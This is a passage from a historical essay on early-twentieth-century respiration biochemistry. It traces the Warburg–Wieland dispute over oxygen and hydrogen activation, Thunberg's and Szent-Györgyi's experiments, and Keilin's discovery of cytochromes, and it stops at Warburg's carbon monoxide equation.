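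The negative results are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem. Many dehydrogenases need a small, loosely bound molecule, later called a coenzyme, which washing can remove along with the fuel. A substance might fail to react in Thunberg's tubes because the coenzyme was gone, even though the muscle had the right enzyme. Succinic dehydrogenase survives washing well. The failures therefore show that this enzyme is selective, but not how many other dehydrogenases the muscle contains.

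Thunberg also studied substances that interfere with the enzyme. Juda Quastel and his co-workers had already found that malonic acid, which is one carbon atom shorter than succinic acid, slows the reaction. Thunberg compared several acids of this family, using about a hundred times as much of each as of succinic acid:

| Acid added to succinic acid | Carbon atoms | Minutes until the dye lost its colour |
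|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9–11 |
| Oxalic | 2 | 31 |
| Malonic | 3 | 360 |
| Glutaric | 5 | 21 |
| Adipic | 6 | 18 |

He explained the effect by proposing that the enzyme works in two stages. The acid first attaches to the enzyme, which then activates the acid's hydrogen. Malonic acid attaches but gives up no hydrogen, so it stops succinic acid from attaching.

This is similar to Warburg's explanation of narcotics, which crowd the fuel off a surface. But a narcotic's effect on charcoal depended on how well it stuck to surfaces in general, whereas here a difference of one carbon atom separates a mild delay from a delay of hours. A general-purpose surface would be unlikely to distinguish between such similar molecules, so Thunberg's results fit much better with an enzyme that has a place for one kind of molecule.

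### The theory of 1922

Wieland set out his theory in a long review, *Über den Mechanismus der Oxydationsvorgänge* (1922), which treated oxygen as one hydrogen acceptor among others. In his theory, methylene blue can replace oxygen because oxygen only takes up hydrogen and does not need to be activated.

For the complete oxidation of glucose, the theory divides the familiar equation in two:

C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6 H₂O → 6 CO₂ + 24 H

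24 H + 6 O₂ → 12 H₂O

Half of the hydrogen comes from the sugar and half from water. All the oxygen the animal breathes in goes into water, while the carbon dioxide gets its oxygen from the sugar and from water. The inhaled oxygen therefore never reacts with carbon in Wieland's account, whereas in Warburg's it reacts with the food.

These equations only give the totals. Wieland and Thunberg still had to find a series of removals that would take a whole food molecule apart, and acetic acid was a difficulty, because it has no obvious pair of hydrogen atoms to lose. They proposed that two molecules each give up one hydrogen atom and join:

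2 CH₃COOH → HOOC–CH₂–CH₂–COOH + 2 H

The product is succinic acid, which Thunberg's enzyme could then oxidize further. Wieland's student Robert Sonderhoff tested this scheme in yeast, using acetic acid marked with deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. As Witkop reports, the succinic acid contained only half the deuterium that the scheme required. The yeast was making it by way of citric acid. This result refuted the scheme, but not the broader claim that cells oxidize food by removing hydrogen.

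The theory also has a consequence for the oxygen. If an oxygen molecule simply accepts two activated hydrogen atoms, the first product should be hydrogen peroxide and not water:

2 H + O₂ → H₂O₂

Traube had found that hydrogen on palladium joins oxygen to form hydrogen peroxide. If the same reaction occurs in cells, they should contain peroxide whenever they respire, unless something destroys it at once. Other researchers could therefore test Wieland's theory by looking for peroxide in cells, and this search became part of the dispute.

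### Does oxygen take the hydrogen directly?

Wieland and Thunberg had good evidence that cells contain specific enzymes that remove hydrogen from food. Schott called Wieland's 1913 evidence quite convincing and thought Thunberg had confirmed it. But Wieland and Thunberg had not tested the other half of the theory, that oxygen takes this hydrogen directly. Thunberg's experiments could not test it because he had pumped the oxygen out of his tubes.

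The milk enzyme does react with oxygen as Wieland's theory described, but it was not a typical example. In the volume by Meyerhof and colleagues, the biochemist Eric Ball lists certain aldehydes among the substances oxidized by enzymes that react quickly and directly with oxygen. He thought these reactions probably contributed little to the cell's energy, because cyanide stops most of the cell's oxygen consumption without affecting them.

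Ball describes a similar problem with methylene blue. A mixture of the dye, a dehydrogenase and its fuel consumes oxygen when exposed to air. The dye picks up hydrogen, passes it to the oxygen and turns blue again. Cyanide does not stop this oxygen uptake either, so it blocks neither the dehydrogenase nor the dye's reaction with oxygen. If the activated hydrogen in a living cell could pass to oxygen this easily, cyanide should not stop the cell from respiring.

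## Why could neither side refute the other in the 1920s?

By the mid-1920s Warburg and Wieland each had a result that the other could not easily explain. Warburg's was that cyanide stops most cells from using oxygen, and Wieland's was that methylene blue lets muscle and bacteria oxidize their food without it. Each man also had answers to the other's result, some of them good. In 1924 Alfred Fleisch, a Swiss physiologist, and Albert Szent-Györgyi used cyanide and methylene blue together and found that respiration needs the activation of both oxygen and hydrogen, but the dispute went on into the 1930s.

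### Four tests

The table gives the predictions in their plainest form, before either side added anything to defend them.

| Test | Warburg's theory | Wieland's theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyanide, with oxygen present | Respiration stops, because cyanide binds the iron | Respiration continues, because dehydrogenases need no iron | Most of the oxygen uptake stops |
| Methylene blue, without oxygen | No oxidation, because there is no oxygen to activate | Food gives its hydrogen to the dye | The dye loses its colour |
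| Methylene blue with cyanide | No oxidation, because cyanide blocks the iron | Food still gives its hydrogen to the dye | The dye still takes up hydrogen, and in air the oxygen uptake returns |
| Hydrogen peroxide as a product | Not expected | Expected whenever cells use oxygen | Not found in most animal tissue, though some enzymes make it |

Warburg's theory accounts for two of the four results, those with cyanide and peroxide, and Wieland's accounts for the other two, both with the dye. Taken strictly, the results contradict both theories. But both sides blamed the results that didn't fit on the method or on some other reaction in the cell, as chemists usually can.

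Even the cyanide result has exceptions. In the volume by Meyerhof and colleagues, Ball notes that cyanide does not affect the respiration of unfertilized eggs of the sea urchin *Arbacia*. Once fertilized, the eggs use much more oxygen, and cyanide blocks this extra uptake. An iron catalyst that cyanide blocks therefore can't explain all the oxygen uptake of every cell, unless something in the unfertilized egg hides the effect. Ball thought the result showed, at best, that another route might exist.

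### Does cyanide poison catalase instead?

Wieland needed to explain why cyanide stops respiration if no iron catalyst activates the oxygen. He proposed that cyanide poisons catalase, the enzyme that destroys the hydrogen peroxide respiration would produce under his theory. The peroxide would then build up and stop respiration by damaging the dehydrogenases. This would explain cyanide's effect without an oxygen catalyst.

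This was a clever reply, because cyanide does inhibit catalase. Catalase turned out to contain haem, and Oppenheimer and Stern (1939), in *Biological Oxidation*, list it among the haem catalysts together with Warburg's respiratory enzyme. Cyanide can bind the iron in either enzyme, so the fact that it poisons respiration doesn't show which one matters.

The quantities are more of a problem for Wieland. In his theory each pair of hydrogen atoms turns one molecule of oxygen into peroxide, which catalase then breaks down:

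H₂O₂ → H₂O + ½ O₂

While catalase works, it returns half of the oxygen, so the cell uses only half a molecule of oxygen for each pair of hydrogen atoms. If cyanide blocks catalase, no oxygen is returned, and each pair uses a whole molecule. Oxygen uptake should therefore double at first and fall only when the peroxide has done enough damage. But cyanide normally makes uptake fall without first raising it. Wieland could still say that the damage is very fast, but he would then also have to explain why cells recover when the cyanide is gone, as Warburg had found.

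Warburg could also point to his charcoal, which contains no enzymes, yet cyanide stops amino acids from oxidising on it. But charcoal breaks down peroxide, so it was not a perfect control. By 1931 he had a better model, which he described in his Nobel lecture. It was a solution of cysteine, an amino acid that contains sulphur, in water with some pyridine and a trace of haemin. When the mixture is shaken with air, the haemin catalyses the oxidation of the cysteine. Cyanide stops this by binding the haemin's trivalent iron, and the amount of oxygen makes no difference, just as in cells.

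The haemin model, which contains no catalase, shows that cyanide can stop an oxidation by binding haem iron directly. It does not prove that cyanide works this way in muscle. Proving that would require knowing whether the dehydrogenases are still intact after cyanide has stopped the tissue's respiration, which a manometer alone can't show.

### The missing peroxide

Wieland's theory implied that respiration produces a large amount of hydrogen peroxide. The 24 hydrogen atoms in his equation for glucose would form 12 molecules of it, so an animal that burned 180 grams of glucose would produce about 408 grams of peroxide in the process. Researchers failed to find peroxide in most animal tissue, and Warburg's supporters could reasonably ask what had happened to it.

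Wieland could again reply that catalase, which Hammarsten had reported in animal tissues in 1914, destroyed the peroxide. This was a fair reply, but it made his theory much harder to test. Warburg expected no peroxide and Wieland now expected no detectable peroxide, so measuring it in ordinary tissue could not show which of them was right.

Some bacteria that lack catalase accumulate peroxide in air, which shows that oxygen can take up hydrogen in the way Wieland described. Animals have such reactions too. The enzymes that Ball describes as reacting directly with oxygen contain flavin, a yellow pigment, and produce hydrogen peroxide. He compares them to incinerators for disposing of unwanted products. Of the four rat tissues he discusses, the liver had the most flavin. It is also among the richest tissues in catalase, as one would expect if catalase removes the peroxide these enzymes produce.

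Wieland had described a real kind of oxidation, and peroxide does appear where it occurs. He was wrong to extend it to respiration as a whole, because cyanide stops most respiration but not the flavin reactions.

### Palladium, dyes and charcoal

Critics also attacked Wieland's work with palladium. Palladium black is a fine powder that readily takes up gases, so it can carry oxygen from the air into a flask that the chemist thinks is free of oxygen. The alcohol in the flask would then lose its hydrogen to this oxygen in an ordinary oxidation, and the hydrogen would end up in water rather than in the metal.

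This is a serious objection to the experiments with palladium alone, but it is less convincing where methylene blue was present. The powder can carry only a limited amount of oxygen, which the reaction would soon use up, yet a small amount of palladium could go on transferring hydrogen to the dye. Free oxygen would also have turned the colourless dye blue again. The objection does not apply to the experiments on vinegar bacteria or to Thunberg's on muscle, because they used no palladium. These experiments were Wieland's best evidence, and he would still have had them even if he had completely lost the argument about the metal, his original model.

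Warburg objected more broadly that dyes and palladium are artificial. No cell contains methylene blue, and a tissue that gives hydrogen to a dye in a tube might never pass hydrogen to anything in the living animal, or do so only as a minor activity.

Later work gave this complaint some support. In *The Oxidative Mechanism in Animal Tissues*, a survey from the later 1930s, Szent-Györgyi points out that the tissue in Thunberg's experiments reduced very little dye compared with the oxygen it takes up in respiration. A fading dye therefore shows that a dehydrogenase is present, but not how much of the tissue's hydrogen it handles. The dye test can also fail to detect an enzyme. Ball mentions a flavin enzyme that oxidizes certain amino acids but does not pass their hydrogen to methylene blue.

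Still, only the acceptor was artificial. The dye stays blue unless the tissue supplies the right enzyme, and the vinegar bacteria made the same acetic acid with the dye as they make in air. Warburg's complaint is a good reason to doubt that oxygen takes hydrogen as the dye does, but not that cells have enzymes for removing hydrogen. His own experiments were open to the same complaint, because they used charcoal made from burnt blood, which cells don't contain.

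### Cyanide and methylene blue together

Thunberg had removed the oxygen from his tubes, and Warburg had blocked its use with cyanide. Fleisch (1924), in *Some Oxidation Processes of Normal and Cancer Tissue*, and Szent-Györgyi, then an assistant at Groningen in the Netherlands, each combined the two approaches. They supplied muscle with succinate, the salt of succinic acid, and left oxygen in the vessel. The experiment has three stages:

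1. With succinate and oxygen, the muscle takes up oxygen.
2. With cyanide as well, the uptake stops.
3. With cyanide and methylene blue, the uptake returns, although the cyanide is still there.

The dye restores the uptake by going round the blockage. As in the mixture that Ball described, it carries hydrogen from the dehydrogenase to oxygen, and cyanide stops neither transfer:

succinate + methylene blue → fumarate + colourless dye

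colourless dye + O₂ → methylene blue + H₂O₂

The entry *Albert von Szent-Györgyi* on Encyclopedia.com describes the result a little differently, stating that the dye lost its blue colour and that this showed it had accepted hydrogen and respiration had been restored. Strictly, the loss of colour shows only that the dye accepted hydrogen. If plenty of oxygen is present, the dye may stay blue, because oxygen restores its colour as fast as the enzyme bleaches it. Only measuring the oxygen can show that it is being used again.

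In the experiment, cyanide stops the reaction with oxygen, but the dye still receives hydrogen. The dye can get that hydrogen only if the dehydrogenase is still removing it from succinate. Cyanide must therefore act somewhere between the removal of the hydrogen and its reaction with oxygen.

In the second stage, the muscle contains succinate, a working dehydrogenase and plenty of oxygen, yet oxygen uptake stops. This counts against Wieland's idea that oxygen simply accepts the activated hydrogen. Something that cyanide can block must normally bring the hydrogen and oxygen together.

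The experiment also makes the catalase explanation much less plausible. Wieland supposed that peroxide had damaged the dehydrogenases, but they still work when the dye is added. The colourless dye also produces peroxide when it reacts with oxygen, while cyanide is inhibiting the catalase. If peroxide stopped respiration, adding the dye should make the inhibition worse.

Warburg's theory also had a gap, because it could explain Thunberg's tubes without a dehydrogenase only if they contained no cyanide. He could suppose that the dye replaces oxygen in his iron cycle and turns bivalent iron back into the trivalent form. Cyanide prevents trivalent iron from oxidizing anything, so if the dye still receives hydrogen from succinate when cyanide is present, a catalyst other than Warburg's iron must be removing it.

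Fleisch and Szent-Györgyi had good evidence that hydrogen activation and oxygen activation are both real, and that muscle needs both to oxidize succinate in the normal way. In his later survey, Szent-Györgyi claimed only that they had given "the first indication" of this. That is fair, because succinate is an unusual fuel. In his early work on lactic acid, then considered the main fuel of muscle, he found that its activated hydrogen could reduce dyes but could not reach oxygen, even without cyanide. In 1935 Ogston and Green tested eleven fuels and found that only succinate could pass its hydrogen on towards oxygen without a further carrier. Ball adds that nobody had yet separated the enzyme for succinate from the components that connect it to oxygen. Fleisch and Szent-Györgyi had therefore picked a fuel whose whole route to oxygen survives in damaged muscle.

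In fertilized *Arbacia* eggs, cyanide inhibits both respiration and the egg's other activity. Methylene blue restores the rate of respiration but not the other activity, according to work by Korr that Ball cites. The dye completes the chemical reaction by a route that is of little use to the cell.

### Why the argument went on

The combined account of 1924 was incomplete because nobody knew what connected the activated hydrogen to oxygen in a healthy cell, although methylene blue could do so in a flask. A supporter of Warburg could still regard the dehydrogenases as a preliminary to the real oxidation, and a supporter of Wieland could regard the cyanide-sensitive step as a detail of how the cell finally disposes of the hydrogen. The connection turned out to be the cytochromes, which Keilin described from 1925 on.

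According to Ball, both schools seemed to agree that oxygen could react directly with the food, releasing the energy in one tremendous burst. They disagreed about which of the two reactants needed preparing. Neither side had much reason to look for a connection between the reactants, since a direct reaction would have no intermediate steps.

The two sides also used methods that measured different parts of respiration. Warburg measured oxygen uptake with a manometer and used poisons to block the catalyst that reacts with oxygen. Uptake then fell whether or not the dehydrogenases still worked. Thunberg recorded the fading of a dye in the absence of air, so his results were the same whether or not the muscle had an oxygen catalyst. Each laboratory could therefore collect sound measurements for years without detecting the other's enzyme. In 1942 Ball still described respiration in two parts,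 working inwards from oxygen as far as the evidence allowed and then starting again from the food.

Chemists would normally settle such a question by purifying the components and mixing them, but they couldn't do this with the respiratory enzyme because nobody had isolated it. Warburg said in his Nobel lecture that the substance was as inaccessible as that of the stars, and Szent-Györgyi wrote some years later that nobody had ever seen it. The Encyclopedia.com entry is therefore wrong to say that Warburg isolated it in 1924.

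There was also a real disagreement, on which the 1924 experiments did not change Wieland's mind. Oppenheimer and Stern thought the greatest obstacle to merging the theories was his belief that dehydrogenases are specific for the substance they take hydrogen from but not for the acceptor. If so, the activated hydrogen should pass to any acceptor, including oxygen, which leaves no role for a special oxygen catalyst. Experiments by Wieland's own school, Bertho's in particular, eventually showed that the enzymes are specific for acceptors too, and that only some of them can use oxygen. Oppenheimer writes in the preface that reconciling the two theories would have been very difficult in 1926, two years after Fleisch's and Szent-Györgyi's experiments, but had become feasible by 1937, partly because both camps had modified their views.

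Both men also wanted to know which activation was the essential one, which is hard to settle by showing that both are necessary. Szent-Györgyi wrote that Warburg had named the respiratory enzyme "with the one-sidedness of a genius", as if it were the only essential catalyst, because all respiration stops when cyanide poisons it. But malonic acid, which blocks the dehydrogenase for succinate, also stops muscle from respiring. Szent-Györgyi found that 4 milligrams of malonate in 4 millilitres of fluid depressed the respiration of minced muscle in much the same way as cyanide. By Warburg's reasoning, the dehydrogenase would also be the only essential catalyst.

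Time magazine simplified the dispute further when Warburg won his Nobel Prize in 1931. It reported that he and Wieland had argued for ten years over whether cellular respiration requires iron. Warburg said it did and Wieland said it didn't. Time added that Wieland's own prize had been for his work on bile, not for research on cells. This account made Warburg's prize look like a verdict in his favor. He did have the better of the argument about iron, but respiration can require iron and still depend on dehydrogenases, as he conceded in his Nobel lecture that December.

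Wieland defended his theory again in the Silliman lectures, published by Yale University Press as *On the mechanism of oxidation* (1932). By 1935 younger biochemists took the combined account for granted. *Über die Bedeutung der Fumarsäure für die tierische Gewebsatmung* (Annau, Banga and colleagues, 1935) opens by stating that the main respiration of animal tissue rests on two large catalytic systems, one that activates oxygen, as Warburg had shown, and one that activates the food, as Wieland had taught. Szent-Györgyi, who wrote that introduction, had held much the same view since 1924. The main difference was that he could now say what lies between the two systems, whereas Warburg, in his 1931 lecture, had still left open whether the cytochromes take part in normal respiration at all.

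## How did Keilin's cytochromes connect the two theories?

In 1925 David Keilin described a pigment, which he named cytochrome, that takes electrons from food and gives them up to oxygen. Its colour changes as it gains and loses electrons, so he could watch the process in living yeast and in the wing muscles of a moth. By 1929 he had placed cytochrome between Wieland's dehydrogenases and an enzyme that, like Warburg's, reacts with oxygen and stops working in cyanide.

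### How a spectroscope shows a pigment in living tissue

A hand spectroscope is a short tube with a narrow slit at one end and a prism inside. The prism spreads white light into a strip of colours, from violet at about 400 nanometres (nm) to red at about 700. If a coloured substance lies between the lamp and the slit, it absorbs some wavelengths, and dark stripes called absorption bands appear where those wavelengths should be. The positions of the bands depend on the substance, so an observer can often recognize a pigment without taking it out of the cell. Their darkness depends on how much of the substance the light passes through.

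Keilin used a microspectroscope, a small spectroscope that replaces the eyepiece of a microscope. Bendall (2004), in *The unfinished story of cytochrome f*, explains that its prism spreads the colours only a little, so the bands look like sharp lines, even in a cloudy suspension or intact tissue. A stronger prism would stretch each band until its edges were too gradual for the eye to notice. With the microspectroscope, however, observers usually drew what they saw by hand and could not reliably place a band to the nearest nanometre. Keilin later thought that with a good spectrophotometer, which measures absorption wavelength by wavelength, his research would probably have taken a less fruitful path.

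Cytochrome gets its colour from haem, a ring with an iron atom at its centre. The ring has alternating single and double bonds, whose electrons spread around it and absorb visible light. The iron interacts with these electrons, so the ring absorbs light differently when the iron gains or loses an electron. Reduced cytochrome, in which the iron is bivalent, has narrow, dark absorption bands that almost disappear when the iron is oxidized to the trivalent state.

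Air makes haemoglobin's two clear bands appear but makes cytochrome's bands fade. Haemoglobin has a free place beside the iron where an oxygen molecule can attach, and it shows the two bands when oxygen is attached. In the cytochromes that Keilin first described, an amino acid of the protein occupies that place. *Direct Electron Transfer of Enzymes Facilitated by Cytochromes* attributes the different spectra of haemoglobin and these cytochromes to this difference.

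### The larva in the horse's stomach

Keilin had come to Cambridge from Paris in 1915 to work on insects, particularly flies whose larvae live inside other animals. His obituary in the journal *Parasitology*, *David Keilin, 1887-1963* (1965), traces the discovery to the larva of the horse bot-fly. This larva spends seven months or more fixed to the wall of a horse's stomach, where its only air is in bubbles the horse swallows with its food. Between bubbles it uses oxygen stored in its haemoglobin. Keilin wanted to know whether the larva makes this haemoglobin or gets it from the horse.

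When he looked at the larva's spectrum, he saw some bands that could not belong to haemoglobin. They were strong under reducing conditions, when haemoglobin's spectrum is hard to see, and nearly vanished on oxidation, when haemoglobin's is plain. He soon found the same bands in other animals, bacteria, yeast and plants. (Years later he also answered his original question. The larva's haemoglobin has only two haems per molecule and holds oxygen very tightly, so it must be the larva's own.)

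Insects happened to suit this work well. Air reaches their muscles through fine tubes rather than in red blood, so most insect muscle contains no haemoglobin to hide a fainter pigment. The flight muscles also respire unusually fast. According to Mesquita, Gaviraghi and colleagues (2021), in *Cytochrome c Oxidase at Full Thrust*, mitochondria, which carry out most of a cell's respiration, fill some 30 to 40 per cent of these muscle cells' volume. In most flying insects, the muscle's oxygen use rises ten to a hundredfold at take-off.

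### MacMunn and Hoppe-Seyler

Charles MacMunn, a British doctor, had described the bands before Keilin, in the mid-1880s. He called the pigment myohaematin in muscle and histohaematin in other tissues. He saw the bands only when the pigment was reduced, and suggested that it had a role in respiration.

Felix Hoppe-Seyler, who had earlier argued that hydrogen activates oxygen, was a leading authority on blood pigments. In 1889 Ludwig Levy published a study of pigeon muscle in the journal Hoppe-Seyler had founded. Levy concluded that an extract MacMunn called "modified" myohaematin was haemochromogen, a breakdown product of haemoglobin.

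In *Ueber das Myohämatin* (1889), MacMunn replied with six objections. The best was that the pigment occurs in animals without haemoglobin, so it can't be a breakdown product of haemoglobin. He invited Levy to look at the wing muscle of a common fly. MacMunn also said the spectrum was visible in fresh muscle from a pigeon that had been bled to death, before any chemical treatment could have created it.

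In *Ueber Muskelfarbstoffe* (1890), Hoppe-Seyler dismissed the point about insects, arguing that observations on lower animals could not settle what caused the bands in higher ones. He had a better argument for pigeon muscle. Slices of it still contained plenty of haemoglobin after thorough washing. Haemoglobin at the surface would take up oxygen and show two bands, while haemoglobin deeper in the slice would lack oxygen and show a single broad band. MacMunn's supposed new spectrum could then be a mixture of the two. When Hoppe-Seyler put a slice in carbon monoxide, it turned bright red and showed only the bands of haemoglobin combined with that gas. He declared the hypothesis of a separate pigment untenable.

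Hoppe-Seyler's carbon monoxide test was less decisive than he thought. Pigeon breast is dark red because its muscle fibres contain their own haemoglobin, which bleeding does not remove. With carbon monoxide attached, this haemoglobin absorbs strongly near 540 and 570 nm and could easily hide faint bands close by. It should not have hidden cytochrome's orange band, near 605 nm, and it is not clear why he missed that one. He had also refused to consider the animals in which the pigment is easiest to see, and had tested it where it is hardest to see.

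He had a stronger case about the extract. It reacted with carbon monoxide, oxygen and acid as haemochromogen does, and MacMunn admitted that after reducing it he couldn't oxidize it again, even by bubbling oxygen through it for an hour, which counted against its being a respiratory pigment. MacMunn could only say that he believed the pigment in the muscle itself was easily reduced and reoxidized. The extract may have been a mixture, because the cytochrome most easily extracted from tissue does not react with oxygen on its own. MacMunn replied once more in 1890, but other researchers largely forgot his work.

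Keilin fully acknowledged MacMunn's earlier work in 1925. Bendall notes that Keilin justified the new name, cytochrome, by saying that the pigment was more widespread and important than even MacMunn had expected. Joseph Barcroft, in whose laboratory Warburg had first seen the improved manometer, refereed the paper for the Royal Society and recommended printing it in full (Barcroft, 1925).

### Shaking yeast with air

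Reduced cytochrome shows four absorption bands. Three are narrow, at about 605 nm in the orange, 565 in the yellow-green and 550 in the green. The fourth, near 520, is broader and fainter. Keilin could see all of them in a thick suspension of baker's yeast, which was cheap and contained no haemoglobin.

When Keilin shook the yeast with air, cytochrome's absorption bands faded. When he let the yeast stand, the cells used up the dissolved oxygen and the bands returned. He could repeat this with the same yeast, so the pigment was switching between two forms without being destroyed. Oxygen was taking electrons from it, and something in the cell was replacing them.

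After Keilin added cyanide, the bands stayed dark even when he shook the yeast with air, so oxygen could no longer take electrons from the pigment. This fits Warburg's view that cyanide blocks the step at which oxygen reacts. It counts against Wieland's explanation, in which cyanide stops respiration by letting peroxide build up and damage the dehydrogenases. If the dehydrogenases had failed while oxygen could still react, the pigment would have lost its electrons and the bands would have faded. The bands also stayed in their usual places, which suggests that cyanide bound something other than the reduced pigment.

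Urethane, one of the narcotics that Warburg had tested on sea-urchin eggs, had roughly the opposite effect. The bands faded in air as usual but were slow to return, because the pigment could still lose electrons to oxygen but was no longer getting many from the food. This fits Warburg's view that narcotics crowd the fuel off surfaces.

Keilin found one exception in yeast and muscle treated with urethane: the 565 nm band stays dark even when the pigments responsible for the 605 and 550 nm bands are completely oxidized (cited in Bendall and Hill, 1955, *Cytochrome components in the spadix*). If urethane only cut off the supply of electrons from food, all the bands should fade.

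Some simple algebra helps to show what the bands measure. Treat cytochrome as a single pigment, and let r be the fraction of it that is reduced. Food reduces the oxidized part at a rate k₁(1 − r), and oxygen oxidizes the reduced part at a rate k₂r. When the colour is steady, the two rates are equal, so:

r = k₁ ÷ (k₁ + k₂)

If oxygen acts nine times as readily as food, only a tenth of the pigment is reduced at any moment. The bands look faint although electrons are passing through steadily. Cyanide brings k₂ close to zero, so r rises towards 1. Urethane brings k₁ down, so r falls towards 0. Respiration slows in both cases, and a manometer would show much the same fall in oxygen uptake, but the spectroscope shows which side has slowed:

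| Yeast | Bands | Oxygen uptake | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaken with air | Faint | Normal | Neither side is blocked |
| Left standing | Dark | Stops | There is no oxygen left |
| Cyanide, shaken with air | Dark | Mostly stops | Oxygen can't take the electrons |
| Urethane, shaken with air | Faint, except at 565 nm | Slows | Mainly the supply of electrons from food |

Keilin also saw the pigment change between its oxidized and reduced forms in a whole animal, by watching a wax moth's wing muscles through a microspectroscope as they rested and worked. This made it much harder to dismiss the colour change as something that happens only in damaged tissue. Warburg could object to methylene blue because no cell contains it, but cytochrome was already present in cells.

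### Three pigments with four bands

Keilin concluded that cytochrome was a mixture of three pigments, which he called a, b and c. A reduced haem compound of this type normally has a strong band and a weaker one closer to the blue end of the spectrum, so three pigments should have six bands. The strong ones are the narrow bands at 605, 565 and 550 nm, while the three weak ones lie so close together that they merge into the broad band near 520 nm.

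The pigment responsible for the 565 nm band must be at least partly independent of the others. If all four bands came from a single pigment with an unusual spectrum, they should darken and fade together, but with urethane they did not. The relative darkness of the bands also differs between organisms, which is easy to understand if cells contain the pigments in different proportions.

Chemical separation later confirmed this for cytochrome c. Keilin and Robin Hill, a Cambridge biochemist, isolated it from baker's yeast and studied its haem in 1930. Isolated cytochrome c has bands at about 550 and 520 nm, the pair that Keilin's explanation requires. According to the obituary, a, b and c differ in both their proteins and the ring that holds the iron. Biochemists still classify cytochromes by the position of the strong band, although Keilin meant the name "cytochrome" to be temporary, until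 the substance's composition was known.

### The scheme of 1929

Keilin set out a fuller account in *Cytochrome and respiratory enzymes* (1929). Martin (1928), in *Referee's report by Charles James Martin*, recommended it for the Royal Society's *Proceedings* but thought it too long, and it still took up 47 pages. In Keilin's scheme, dehydrogenases take hydrogen from food and reduce cytochrome, and a separate enzyme, the oxidase, uses oxygen to oxidize it again. For one pair of hydrogen atoms, with AH₂ as the food molecule, the two steps are:

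AH₂ + 2 cytochrome (Fe³⁺) → A + 2 H⁺ + 2 cytochrome (Fe²⁺)

2 cytochrome (Fe²⁺) + 2 H⁺ + ½ O₂ → 2 cytochrome (Fe³⁺) + H₂O

The cytochrome ends as it began, and the sum is:

AH₂ + ½ O₂ → A + H₂O

Wieland's hydrogen activation takes place in the first step and Warburg's oxygen activation in the second. Electrons pass from the food to the oxygen without the two ever meeting, while the hydrogen's protons enter the surrounding water and rejoin the electrons at the end. Both men had thought of oxidation partly as the transfer of atoms to or from the food, but the iron in cytochromes can connect the two reactions by changing its valency, without carrying any atoms across.

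Keilin needed a separate oxidase because cytochromes a, b and c do not react with oxygen quickly enough on their own. His later work with his colleague Edward Hartree showed this for cytochrome c. A solution of the reduced pigment is stable in air, but it became oxidized at once when they added it to a suspension of ground heart muscle, so something in the muscle was catalysing its reaction with oxygen. In 1929 Keilin had been able to infer such an enzyme from the effects of cyanide, but he could not see a separate absorption band for it, and no one had yet proved that it was Warburg's respiratory enzyme.

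The scheme also explains the result that Fleisch and Szent-Györgyi got in 1924 with cyanide and methylene blue. Cyanide stops the oxidase, so cytochrome stays reduced and can accept no more electrons from succinate. The dye carried electrons from succinate to oxygen, roughly as cytochrome and the oxidase do in a healthy cell. The scheme makes the missing peroxide less puzzling too. Because a separate enzyme reacts with the oxygen, there is no reason to assume that peroxide is the product, though Keilin did not know how the oxidase makes water.

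Keilin's cytochrome was a third component that both of the disputed reactions act on, and each reaction changes it visibly. This made it more useful than a hypothetical "unknown carrier" between succinate and oxygen, which someone could have proposed in 1924. Researchers could now block one reaction and check whether the other still worked, in the same cells and without adding a dye, which neither Warburg's manometer nor Thunberg's tubes had allowed.

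The heart-muscle preparation gave the clearest demonstration. It contained dehydrogenase, cytochrome and oxidase but no fuel, so its cytochrome was fully oxidized and the bands were absent. The bands quickly appeared when Keilin and Hartree added succinic acid, and faded again when they shook the mixture with air. Their appearance depends on the dehydrogenase that Thunberg had studied, and their fading depends on the oxidase, which cyanide blocks.

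### What Keilin had not shown

Seeing a pigment gain and lose electrons does not show how much of the cell's respiration passes through it. The bands measure the balance between gain and loss, so a pigment that is one-tenth reduced could be carrying nearly all the electrons or very few. The bands of a pigment on a side branch would also darken without oxygen and fade in air. Keilin came to regard cytochrome as "the main natural pathway" from food to oxygen, and the effect of cyanide on both the bands and the oxygen uptake made this likely. To prove it, he would have had to measure how fast electrons pass through cytochrome and compare that with the rate of respiration, but the microspectroscope was badly suited to this. In 1931 Warburg still left the question open.

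Organisms also differ in how they connect the pigments. Bendall and Hill studied mitochondria from the spadix of an arum, the fleshy spike at the center of the flower. With succinate and cyanide present, the bands of cytochromes a and c stayed dark in air, as in yeast, but the band near 560 nm faded considerably. Some of the pigment in this plant could evidently lose electrons by a route that cyanide does not block.

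The first step of the scheme was also incomplete, because most dehydrogenases other than succinate dehydrogenase need further carriers, which biochemists identified during the 1930s. As late as 1939, Keilin and Hartree wrote in *Cytochrome and cytochrome oxidase* that the only direct function they had been able to establish for the oxidase was the oxidation of reduced cytochrome.

Keilin had not established the order of the three cytochromes either. When air enters the yeast, the bands fade too quickly and too close together for the eye to tell which pigment loses its electrons first. In the urethane experiment, b stays reduced while a and c are oxidized, perhaps because b lies closer to the food and urethane stops it from passing electrons to the other two. But b would also stay reduced if it were on a separate branch to oxygen and urethane blocked that branch.

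## How was Warburg's enzyme identified as cytochrome oxidase?

By 1929 Keilin had inferred that an enzyme oxidizes cytochrome, but he could not observe it directly. Warburg could not observe his respiratory enzyme directly either, so between 1926 and 1931 he blocked it with carbon monoxide and measured which colours of light reversed the block. This gave him the enzyme's absorption spectrum without his having to isolate it. In 1938 Keilin and his colleague Edward Hartree found a pigment in heart muscle whose compound with carbon monoxide has almost the same spectrum. They called it cytochrome a₃, and it turned out to be the part of cytochrome oxidase that reacts with oxygen.

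### Carbon monoxide and cyanide

The enzyme was too scarce and too unstable to purify, but its effect on respiration was large enough to measure. In one of the iron solutions Warburg used as a model, each iron atom passed on about 2,000 oxygen molecules an hour, so a poison would reduce oxygen uptake by about 2,000 molecules an hour for each iron atom it blocked.

Experiments with cyanide had already suggested that the enzyme contained iron, but cyanide also binds copper. Carbon monoxide was more informative. According to Burk's *Warburg, Otto Heinrich*, Warburg made the discovery in yeast by raising the concentration of the gas from 5 per cent to 95 per cent or more.

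The two poisons bind the iron at different points in its cycle. Cyanide binds the trivalent form, whereas carbon monoxide binds the bivalent form, which would otherwise react with oxygen:

Fe + O₂ → FeO₂

Fe + CO ⇌ FeCO

Extra oxygen reduces the effect of carbon monoxide because more of the enzyme's iron reacts with oxygen instead. It does not change the effect of cyanide, which does not compete with oxygen for the same form of the iron.

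### How much respiration is left?

Warburg measured respiration at different pressures of the two gases and found a simple rule, which he gave in a lecture printed in the journal *Naturwissenschaften* (1928):

(FeO₂ ÷ FeCO) × (CO ÷ O₂) = K

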